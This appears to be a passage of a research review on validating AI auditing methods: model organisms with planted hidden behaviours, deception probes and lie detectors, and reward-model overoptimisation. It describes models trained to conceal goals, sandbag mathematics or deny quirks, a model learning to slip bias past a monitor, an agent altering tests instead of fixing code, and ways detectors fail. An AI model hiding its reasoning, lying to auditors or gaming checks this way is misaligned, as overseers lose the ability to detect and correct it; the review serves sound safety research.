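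The team attributes the trace to overfitting. All the training examples concern the same subject, so a model can fit them better by always representing that subject, even in unrelated text. In support of this, removing the difference from the activations made three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Broad chat training, which uses varied examples, left little or no trace.

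This is a problem for premise 3, resemblance. A tool that reads the trace could do very well on organisms yet find nothing in a model that acquired the same behaviour during broad training. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, also advise caution about extrapolating from narrowly fine-tuned models, but they give reasons not to dismiss them. Some companies deploy narrowly fine-tuned models, so the results apply directly to those. A future scheming model might also resemble a narrowly trained one in some ways, for example if signs of its scheming appeared in unrelated contexts.

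### Organisms that behave alike but differ in readability

A planted behaviour is easier to detect when the model shows it more often, which makes it hard to compare planting methods fairly. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to control for this. They gave two small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a fixation on submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk with seven methods and adjusted the training until the models showed it at similar rates, in most cases within 6 percentage points of a reference model.

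The organisms still differed widely in how easily white-box tools could reveal the quirk. No training method consistently made the quirk easiest to detect, and the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. When the team repeated the training for the baking quirk with the data in a different order, the results hardly changed, so the differences between methods were probably not due to chance in a single training run.

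One of the seven methods was meant to be more realistic, imitating a model that picks up a quirk during normal development. The developers of OLMo, one of the two base models, have published its training data, so the team could repeat the DPO stage of its training with the quirk worked into the data. In every comparison, the resulting organisms were the hardest or second hardest to read with two of the tools: activation steering, which works like step 4 above, and the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

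Distillation also made quirks harder to identify. The team trained a clean model on the replies of an existing organism built on the other base model. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the original organisms, but only 16.3 percent in the distilled ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that text written specially to plant a quirk has an unnatural style, which leaves a signature in the model. A distilled model learns the quirk from replies in its teacher's ordinary style, so it may not acquire the signature.

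These results also cast doubt on mixing unrelated text into the training data as a remedy. Minder and colleagues had found that this greatly reduced the trace, though it also weakened the planted beliefs in some models. Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data while keeping the quirk equally frequent. In eight comparisons on OLMo, the activation oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four.

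Their models are far smaller than the ones developers want to audit, and the planted quirks are harmless. The rankings may not carry over, but the variation still matters because a developer who tests a tool on model organisms made in only one way can't tell how much of its score is due to the planting method.

### Realistic training and an intact model

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a result that seems to suggest the opposite. They argue that a good model organism must show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise, keep the original model's knowledge and chat ability, and carry no obvious signs of the training in its writing or activations.

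They applied these criteria to 19 of the OLMo organisms from the Lottery and read their activations with the logit lens. This tool takes activations from partway through the model and uses the model's final step to turn them into predictions of the next word. The lens revealed the quirk better in organisms that had kept more of the original model's abilities. Its performance correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test and at 0.61 with chat quality. In one pair, both models showed the baking quirk about 71 percent of the time, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens produced baking words more often for the undamaged model.

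Szablewski and colleagues varied how the quirk got into the model and found that more realistic training often made the quirk harder to read. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the original model survived and found that organisms closer to the original were easier to read. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of realism.

Crude fine-tuning could make a quirk easier or harder to read. It may leave a signature of the training data, which helps an auditor, but it may also damage the model's normal processing, which hinders any tool that relies on it. The logit lens uses the model's own final step to translate activations into words, so this damage could plausibly make its output less informative. The evidence that realistic training hides a quirk comes mainly from activation oracles and steering, which may benefit more from the signature. The logit lens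 was also an exception in the Lottery, where more realistic training did not make the Italian-food quirk especially hard to read with that tool.

Neither paper varies signature and damage separately, so this explanation is untested. Some of the correlation could also come from the quirks, since the 19 organisms cover three quirks and some are easier to read than others. Wang and colleagues have better evidence. They used DPO to retrain 80 organisms that had hidden decision rules, and the logit lens improved most for the organisms whose general abilities recovered most.

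Their results on medical models, however, show that intact models are not always easier to read. They planted biases about patients' race, sex or age, and used a variant of the logit lens to read the models. Models with the racial bias tended to be easier to read if they had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but those with the bias about sex tended to be harder to read if they had kept more chat ability (−0.40).

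One of their techniques could help to test the explanation. They average an organism's weights with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_organism

Lowering q moves the model organism back toward the original model. In one model with an age bias, the bias appeared about as often until q fell below 0.8, while medical accuracy and the naturalness of the model's reasoning recovered as q fell. Researchers could lower q to reduce the damage while keeping the behaviour constant, then see which tools improve. They would also have to check the signature at each step, because averaging may weaken it too.

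### Labels that do not match the model

All these tests assume that a model has the behaviour its creators tried to plant. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (November 2026) reported checking this for 13 AuditBench models before using them to test a new tool. They set two requirements in advance. A model had to show its documented behaviour in more than 50 percent of responses to prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than Qwen3-14B, the model it was made from, with the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

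Only seven models passed. The six that failed were supposed to flatter users, defer to users' mistakes, promote themselves, favour Russian interests, write reward functions that an AI could exploit, and hide messages about AI welfare in synthetic data.

A model that fails may still have the behaviour. The behaviour might appear in only 40 percent of responses, or the original Qwen might already flatter people so often that the organism hardly differs from it. Some of the behaviours are also meant to be subtle, so the AI judge may have missed them. Sheshadri and colleagues had done their own check of the Qwen models and concluded that they did display their behaviours, but they compared average scores with the original model's and did not set a minimum rate.

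Even so, a doubtful label can make an audit's score too low or too high. Suppose a model labelled as a flatterer does not flatter anyone. An investigator that correctly finds no flattery fails the audit, while one that lists flattery among its ten guesses because it is a common fault gets credit for finding it. In the extreme case where all six models lacked their planted behaviours, an investigator that reported only the behaviours present would score 7 out of 13, or 54 percent. A developer might then blame the tool for errors in the labels.

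The check does not directly undermine the AuditBench results above. Kane and colleagues tested only Qwen models trained with transcripts and KTO, whereas the main results come from Llama models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that every Llama model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did, even after concealment training, though this is a weaker standard than the one the Qwen models failed.

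An answer key can also omit behaviours that a model learned by accident. In an early version of AuditBench, an error in the KTO data taught some models to continue past their own reply and write the user's next message. The team found this in 20.3 percent of 11,060 audit transcripts, almost always with KTO models. An investigator could have correctly reported this behaviour and received no credit, because it was not the planted one. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

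Researchers can reduce these problems by checking an organism before they use it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) does this for models trained to satisfy a particular authority, such as the grader that scores their work. The researchers first asked each model whom it was trying to satisfy, and the model trained to please the grader chose the grader on 99 percent of questions. They then tested the models' behaviour in new scenarios where the authorities disagreed. The second test matters because a model's description of itself may be wrong.

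Strict screening also limits what a test can show. Kane and colleagues' new tool fine-tunes a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how readily the model adopts it. The tool distinguished all seven organisms that remained after screening from the original Qwen. This shows that it can detect behaviours that are already clear on the right prompts, but the screening had removed the faint ones, which an auditor is more likely to miss. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how often the tool misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

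### What a comparison between tools supports

A defender of planted behaviours can accept most of these criticisms and still use models with these behaviours to compare tools, because every tool is tested on the same models. If fine-tuning makes all the behaviours unrealistically easy to find, every score may be too high, but the better tool should still score higher.

This works only if the artefacts help every tool about equally, and there is good evidence that they don't. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes a particularly useful artefact. The document-trained Qwen models mentioned the name of the fictional model or its maker in 15.2 percent of 18,584 completions, even though they weren't told that they were PRISM-4. When asked what had inspired the author of an unspecified book, the flattery model answered that it was the way PRISM-4 mixes analysis with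 personal praise.

One of AuditBench's creators replied that they had made little use of the Qwen models. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, but agreed that the quirks were more conspicuous than is ideal for testing audits. A separate group reported building a tool that looks for such leaks by comparing how well the organism and a trusted model predict a piece of text, then picking out the text with the largest gap. They wrote that an investigator with this tool succeeded in about 73 percent of AuditBench audits, more than with any other tool tested so far. They also warned that a future deceptive model would not leak in this way. The best tool on the benchmark might therefore not help investigators audit such a model.

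A comparison of auditing tools supports a conclusion only about models with behaviours planted in the same way. Extending it to other models requires evidence that the ranking holds across many planting methods, including realistic ones. AuditBench does not provide that evidence for its best tools. Scaffolded text completion is clearly better than chat on models trained on documents, but no tool has a substantial advantage on models trained with transcripts and KTO.

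Failures can be more informative than successes. If a tool misses a behaviour that has left an obvious trace, there is little reason to expect it to find the same behaviour without one. Honesty steering did worse than chat across the types of AuditBench model, which is a good reason not to give it to this investigator in this form. But the logit lens results suggest that a tool might fail on an organism because fine-tuning has damaged the model, so researchers should check the organism's general abilities before they reject the tool.

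The discussion of *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case organisms, which should set an upper limit on the difficulty of a problem, from organisms built to resemble real models. A worst-case organism need not be realistic. If it hides a behaviour better than any real model would, a tool that finds the behaviour there should also find it in a real model.

To use this argument, researchers have to show that the organism is harder for the particular tool they are testing. Training a model to deny its behaviour in conversation may not be enough. Audits with scaffolded text completion still succeeded 82.6 percent of the time on the AuditBench models that were trained on documents and then given the stronger concealment training. This may be because the concealment training used conversations and the tool does not. A model that concealed its behaviour in every format could be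 much harder to audit.

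## Lie detectors tested on statements known to be lies

The simplest way to audit a model is to ask what it is hiding. The answer is useful only if the auditor can tell a sincere denial from a lie, which is what lie detectors are for. Most research on them defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. The labels used to test a lie detector must therefore reflect what the model believed when it made each statement, and nobody can observe that directly.

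### How the 2025 probes work

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published deception probes that later researchers often use as a baseline. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt one of them as follows:

1. Take a set of factual statements, and put either an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deceive in front of each.
2. Cut off the last five words of each statement, which usually include the part that makes it true or false.
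3. Record the activations of one layer at the last five remaining tokens, and train a classifier to tell the two instructions apart.
4. To score a new response, average the classifier's output over all its tokens.
5. Set the threshold so that the probe flags 1 percent of replies to a collection of routine requests.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 percent of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe judges each reply by its average score across tokens, but the code set the threshold so that 1 percent of all tokens in the routine replies exceeded it. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 percent of replies exceeded it, the probe caught 73.2 percent of lies in a role-playing test, down from 96 percent.

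The correction changed only the threshold. Fewer lies exceeded the new threshold, so it must be higher than the old one, which was too low to keep false alarms to 1 percent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable and that a small choice, such as which layer to use, could greatly change the share of lies caught.

A separate problem is that the probe may detect the instruction rather than lying, since only the instruction differs between the two conditions in step 3. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control experiment in which probes were run on replies that stated no answer, so none was more of a lie than another. The probes could still identify which instruction the model had received.

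Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes for shortcuts of this kind. In one test, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer appears in round brackets and a false one in square brackets, so a probe that treats disobedience as a sign of lying gets both wrong. Another test makes false answers more likely than true ones by showing the model examples in which a scoring rule rewards mistakes. A third gives the model a character who privately believes something false. Each probe failed at least one test. The team then trained a new probe on simple facts, including true answers that broke an instruction. It passed all three tests, though it may still rely on a cue that nobody has tested.

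### The missing answer key

Avoiding these shortcuts would not answer Smith and colleagues' objection that researchers have no examples of strategic deception they can label with confidence. The team gives three reasons.

It is hard to tell a strategy from a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player expects the opponent to think. An experimenter could test whether the dog's whining is a learned habit or a strategy by seeing whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is obviously sceptical.

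Similar doubts arise with language models. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned this to get past the monitor, or it may simply have acquired a habit of writing that way. If a deception detector doesn't flag the summaries, researchers can't tell whether it has made a mistake until they know which explanation is right.

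Role-play causes a different problem, because a model that says something false in character may not be trying to deceive anyone. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent and the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely answered that everything was secure, which MASK would count as dishonest. But its reply began "I snap to attention" and went on to describe the agent's expression, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, most of the models rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real users. The researchers note that the question itself may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts were.

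A prompt can also change what a model believes. The team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. But after a MASK scenario, Gemini almost always gave its real identity once the team told it to stop role-playing. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen also had a different effect from telling it that it was Qwen, so the team doubts that Gemini was merely following instructions when told it was Qwen. If the prompt did convince Gemini, "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake, but a researcher who had checked Gemini's belief under another prompt would have labelled it a lie.

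These problems affect Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025 to test detectors. It covers lies that models tell on instruction, under pressure or after fine-tuning. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the instructed lies. In that part, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. This assumes that the instruction doesn't change what the model believes.

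Another part of Liars' Bench asks questions about hazardous science, in the hope that models will give wrong answers to prevent harm. In an early version, which Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised, the user says that a correct answer will help make a biological weapon. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong option and then told the user it was trying to disrupt the plan. A model that wanted to deceive the user would presumably not have said so.

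Some of the answers treated as correct in this part may be wrong too, so a response that departs from them may be true. Cooney and colleagues had an AI checker review the responses from Llama 3.3 70B. The checker disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34 percent of the cases labelled as lies and 13 percent of those labelled honest. The researchers are not sure how much this affects published results.

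### Ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues also consider several workarounds, such as looking for statements that a model knows to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Examples of these are easier to produce than examples of strategic deception, and a detector of knowing falsehoods would catch any strategic deception that relies on them. But researchers would still have to establish what the model believed, so they would face the same doubts about reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs. The detector would also miss true but misleading statements.

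Labels could instead come from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If the reasoning states an intention to deceive, the label is usually clear. But if a model deceives without writing down its intention, its response will be labelled honest. A detector that recognises only written intentions could then get a perfect score.

Researchers can also fine-tune a model to hold a particular belief and to lie about it. They have to check that the training worked. In earlier experiments, models sometimes did not adopt the planted belief, especially if it was implausible. Training the model to hide the belief makes this harder to check, because the model will no longer say what it believes.

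Deception that arises without a constructed test may be a more convincing example, particularly in AI agents. An agent's actions can contradict its words, as when it claims to have fixed a program but has altered the tests instead. Yet such cases often have more possible explanations than a constructed test does, and current models may not deceive strategically in these settings. Smith and colleagues still regard this as one of the more promising directions. They consider all these approaches useful, but think none provides the reliably labelled examples needed to validate a lie detector.

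### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to build a better answer key and used it to test four detectors:

- **Reasoning judge:** another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation and the chain of thought, and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.
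- **Apollo probe:** the probe from 2025, with the corrected threshold.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** after each response, the researchers ask the model whether it lied, and the probe reads its activations as it answers yes or no. They trained the probe on conversations that included this question.
- **Unrelated questions:** the researchers ask 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the response. A classifier then looks for a pattern in how likely the model was to answer yes or no to each.

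They first tested the detectors on prompted lies. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked the model the same questions with instructions that led it to be honest or to lie. Some instructions put the model under pressure, and others gave it a role to play. Half told it to maintain the lie if challenged. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlations between balanced accuracy and capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

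For lies that come from training, the team surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Llama 3.3 70B, the base model for many of them, also seems to be unreliable at reporting its own behaviour. Before any special training, it confessed on 17.5 to 20 percent of questions about four hidden behaviours it did not have. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 percent.

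The team therefore fine-tuned those two Qwen models into 13 new organisms, each with one of seven hidden behaviours. Some secretly assumed the user was a woman, for example, and others deliberately made mistakes on maths questions asked in English. The organisms mentioned the behaviour in their reasoning but denied it in their answers. The researchers kept a denial as a lie only if the reasoning clearly showed the model knew about the behaviour.

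The three detectors that do not read the reasoning did much worse on these organisms than on prompted lies from the same base models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

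The reasoning judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but it still tended to score lies above honest statements (AUROC 0.75). Much of its failure therefore came from the threshold, which the team had set using routine replies.

In a follow-up test without fine-tuning, the researchers used a prompt to make an ordinary Qwen model conceal an assumption about the user's sex. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were again close to chance, so they seem to be poor at detecting this sort of lie whether it comes from a prompt or from fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so fine-tuning probably does explain its poor result on the organisms with the same secret.

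### Verifying a belief is already lie detection

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in their method. To label a denial as a lie, they have to show that the model believes the opposite, which is what a lie detector is supposed to detect. Their test set can therefore contain only lies that some method has already identified.

This favours the reasoning judge, because it reads the same chain of thought that the researchers used to choose the lies. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and reveals 60 of them in its reasoning, and the researchers keep only those 60. If the judge catches 54 of them, it scores 90 percent on the test, but it may have caught only 54 of the 100. A probe that catches half of all lies, whether or not the reasoning reveals them, scores 50 percent. The judge therefore leads the probe by 40 percentage points on the test, though its lead across all 100 lies may be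 only 4 points.

The judge is in a similar position to Roxanne, who checked her fuel gauge against its own readings. The test is less circular for the probes, which can fail, and did fail, on lies that the reasoning has exposed. Their scores could still be too high, because a belief that a model states clearly in its reasoning may also be easier to find in its activations. Cooney and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much making a lie detectable by one method makes it easier to detect by others.

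For evidence beyond the denials, the team gave the organisms new tasks in which the hidden belief should matter. When a user asks for "I went to the bakery" in French, for example, the translation depends on the speaker's sex. The organisms with a secret belief about the user's sex acted on it in 60 percent of such tasks for one base model and 78 percent for the other. A perfect score was unlikely, since a model could often give an acceptable answer without using the belief. The organisms that underperformed in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94 percent of new problems.

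These results suggest that the model organisms had more than a habit of denial, but they don't show that a model had the belief in mind during any particular denial. The check on mathematics again relied on written reasoning.

### Probes trained on 163,016 transcripts

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, in *Telling FIBS*, reported much better results on some of the same organisms. They trained their probes on FIBS, a new dataset of 163,016 transcripts. Most of its falsehoods contradict something earlier in the same conversation, so anyone can label them without knowing what a particular model believes. For instance, the researchers take a conversation in which an assistant answered honestly, add the question "Did you answer accurately?", and have the assistant reply "No". They also include dishonest first answers and truthful replies, so that neither the first answer nor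 the reply alone reveals the label. Using Claude Fable 5 to check the labels, they estimated that 0.74 percent were wrong.

Their most flexible probe, the axial probe, is a small transformer. It reads six layers at every token of the final question and answer, while each of Cooney and colleagues' probes reads one layer. In the main tests, the team deleted the model's reasoning, added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and ran the probe once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No". If the original response was a lie, "Yes" is another lie and "No" is true, so the difference between the two scores should be large.

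The team then tested the probes on lies that a reader couldn't identify from the conversation. One test used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers added a hint that the answer key favoured a different option, and selected cases in which the model switched without mentioning the hint in its answer. They then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key. The axial probe was close to perfect at recognising a false "Yes" from all but the smallest Qwen model.

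Another test used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. However, the researchers used only responses that an AI judge rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which excluded 81 to 92 percent of each model's answers. The judge also assessed whether an answer was false, but a false answer does not by itself show that the model knew it was false.

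The closest comparison with the earlier work uses eight organisms with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The researchers asked each organism about its own goal, where a denial is a lie, and about other organisms' goals, where a denial is honest. The last column of the table shows the share of lies that the axial probe caught when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 percent of honest denials.

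| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies the probe caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud provider to business customers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
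| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms in English mathematics | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

Self-report is a simple baseline that asks the organism whether it responded truthfully and compares how likely it is to say "No" and "Yes". Its median AUROC was 0.91, the same as the probe's. These organisms had learned to deny their goals, but their answers to a general question about honesty still partly revealed that they were lying. Smith and colleagues warn that simple questions work well on models that make little effort to hide their lies, and that more capable deceivers may be harder to expose. The hidden-goal results therefore don't show that the probe can find a lie when questioning fails.

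The best evidence that the probe responds to more than wording comes from the organism that promotes a cloud provider, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves. The model pursues this goal only when its instructions describe the user as a business customer. When they describe a free-tier user, it behaves like the original model, so the same denial of the goal is true. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 94 percent of denials to business customers and 2 percent of those to free users. It still tended to score the true denials higher than honest answers about other goals, with an AUROC of 0.75. Some trace of the goal may remain in the free-tier setting, or the subject of the question may affect the score.

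The probe did worst on the organism that underperforms in mathematics. The researchers suspect that this model did not really believe it had the goal when it answered the question. In its reasoning, it tended to write that it was "trained to" underperform, as if repeating a fact about itself. When the conversation already included an example of the organism answering a mathematics question in its usual way, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The researchers conclude that the probe was probably working correctly.

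The improvement could also have come from the example putting evidence of the underperformance into the conversation, which made the denial more like the falsehoods in the training data. If the researchers' explanation is right, they mislabeled these denials, which they had counted as lies because the reasoning revealed the goal. If such reasoning can appear without the belief, some labels for the other organisms may also be wrong.

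### What changed between the two studies

Comparing the "near chance" results of June with the 99.7 percent AUROC of October would be misleading, because the first is a balanced accuracy and the second comes from an organism that the earlier study did not include. On the seven shared behaviours, the median AUROC was 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.94 for the axial probe.

The design of the probe explains at least part of this difference. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained simple single-layer probes on FIBS, and their median AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The more complex design accounts for between about half and all of the improvement. The rest, at most about 0.11, could come from the training data or from differences in the test, and the team has not separated these two effects. The training data were very different, since the Did-You-Lie probe was trained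 only on answers about which countries famous cities are in.

The tests differed in several ways. Cooney and colleagues averaged results over organisms made from two base models, while the later study used only the newer one. The two teams also asked different questions and chose different honest answers for comparison. The axial probe's 0.94 comes from a version of the test that left the organism's reasoning, which included the hidden goal, in the conversation. When the team removed the reasoning and added the question about truthfulness, the average fell from 0.95 to about 0.82 for the two organisms with a belief about the user's sex, but stayed at about 0.91 for the four modelled on AuditBench.

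The later study shows that a probe can often recognise these lies without access to the reasoning. But the team again kept only the lies that a monitor had identified from the chain of thought, so the study does not show that a probe can recognise lies the model never reasoned about in writing. Neither team trained its model organisms to evade its detectors, and all the hidden goals were planted.

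Hollinsworth and colleagues also point out that a model might have a harmful goal only when it adopts a certain persona, much as their own organism promotes the cloud provider only to business customers. An auditor who questions the model at another time could get a sincere denial, which even a perfect lie detector would not flag.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one useful auditing tool among several, even if it actually detects something that often accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that a detector can justify a confident claim about what a model believes, for example that there is less than a 5 percent chance that the model believes it has a goal of escaping its developers' control.

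The results on hidden goals show that an alarm from a lie detector can be much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a certain goal, and that a model with the goal would lie about it. The model denies having the goal, and the auditor checks the denial with a probe that catches 40 percent of lies and raises false alarms on 2 percent of honest denials, which is about how the axial probe performed on a typical organism. If the probe raises an alarm, the probability that the model has the goal rises to 83 percent, but if it doesn't, the probability falls only to 13 percent.

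An alarm would thus be a good reason to investigate further, as the weak hope requires, but the absence of an alarm would provide little reassurance. To bring the probability below 5 percent, the probe would have to catch about 80 percent of lies at the same false-alarm rate. Repeating the question would not help much if the probe can barely detect that model's lies, as happened with the organism that underperformed in mathematics. The auditor also has to assume that the rates measured on planted goals apply to the model under investigation.

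Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is far beyond current methods, while the weak hope remains plausible. The later probes strengthen the case for the weak hope, although they have yet to beat simple questioning on the hidden goals. The strong hope also faces the problem that a capable model might recognise when researchers are testing a detector and make its lies easy to spot, then lie more subtly in use. It would also require tests that put at least as much pressure on the detector as training a real model might, perhaps by training organisms specifically to evade it.

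### When models write down less of their reasoning

Answer keys based on written reasoning may become harder to build. Smith and colleagues expect that future models may be able to plan a deception without writing it out, hide their reasoning in a code, or reason in a form other than language. Hollinsworth and colleagues call the chain of thought a fragile basis for monitoring. They cite cases in which developers accidentally put training pressure on it, and evidence that models can do more and more without it.

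The reasoning judge would lose accuracy first. On prompted lies, its balanced accuracy was 0.98 for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, the two most capable of the 31 models studied, but only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning before answering. Llama is also less capable than those models, but the Apollo probe scored 0.84 on it, which suggests that there was a signal the judge could not detect.

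The effect on the answer key is less obvious, because it can make a test look better than it is. If researchers drop every response whose reasoning doesn't reveal a lie, the test set will contain fewer and fewer of the lies that models tell, and a detector could keep a high score while missing a growing share of them. If researchers instead label those responses as honest, any lie the detector correctly flags among them will count as a false alarm.

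Statements can sometimes be labeled as lies without written reasoning from the model. A model's choice of a masculine or feminine ending in French can reveal what it assumes about the user, and giving the same answer to a question ten times is evidence of what it believes. But both methods use a belief from one setting to label a statement in another, where the prompt may have changed that belief. For example, a hint that the answer key marks D might persuade a model that D is right. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. If the hint changed the answer, "Yes" is false even if the hint also changed the model's belief. But it is a lie only if the model knows what it would otherwise have said.

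## Reward models tested on answers already ranked

The lie detectors in the previous section were tested on models that nobody had trained to evade them, but developers normally do train models against reward models. A developer tests a reward model on answers that people have already ranked, then uses its scores to select new answers or to train the model that writes them. Both uses favour answers that score highly, including those the reward model overrates.

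### From comparisons to scores

People usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method, in which annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. In one example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is, and the annotator prefers an answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa to one that says "Jacob Zuma". Developers then replace the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, and train the model to give preferred answers higher numbers.

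The training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the same function as in the formula for a probe. A lead of one point means a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points means 95 percent. Training minimises the average of log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which is large when the rejected answer has the higher score. Since only the difference between scores matters, adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A score of 5 therefore means that an answer is likely to be preferred to one that scores 4 on the same prompt, but not that it is good.

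Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy on ranked pairs that were not in its training data. They count how often the model scores the higher-ranked answer above the other, which would be 50 percent of the time with random guessing.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores train the language model itself, which researchers then call the policy. Training usually tries to maximise

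average score − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the model before this training, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from the original ones. The penalty is there because a policy that moves too far may exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

### How selection finds the mistakes

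If 1 percent of a model's answers to a prompt are bad, a reward model might score them above all the others, perhaps because they cite impressive sources that don't exist. If it ranks the other answers correctly, it will still get about 98 percent of random pairs right, because only about 2 percent of pairs contain both a bad answer and an ordinary one.

A single draw from the model produces a bad answer 1 percent of the time. The answer the reward model picks from 100 draws is bad whenever at least one of the 100 is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The reward model is as accurate as before, but its rare mistake now appears in most of the selected answers.

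Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Multiplying each answer's original probability by exp(r/τ), then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the policy that maximises the objective above. If bad answers start with a 1 percent share of the probability and score two points more than the rest, which for simplicity all score the same, their share rises to 36 percent at τ = 0.5 and 97 percent at τ = 0.25. Training can also push the policy toward answers unlike any of the ranked test answers.

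### Measuring the gap with a stand-in for people

To find out how far true quality falls behind the score, researchers need to measure true quality repeatedly during optimisation. Human judgements are too expensive for this, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores stood for true quality. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. The team trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised answers against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

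The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score continued to rise. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- For best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

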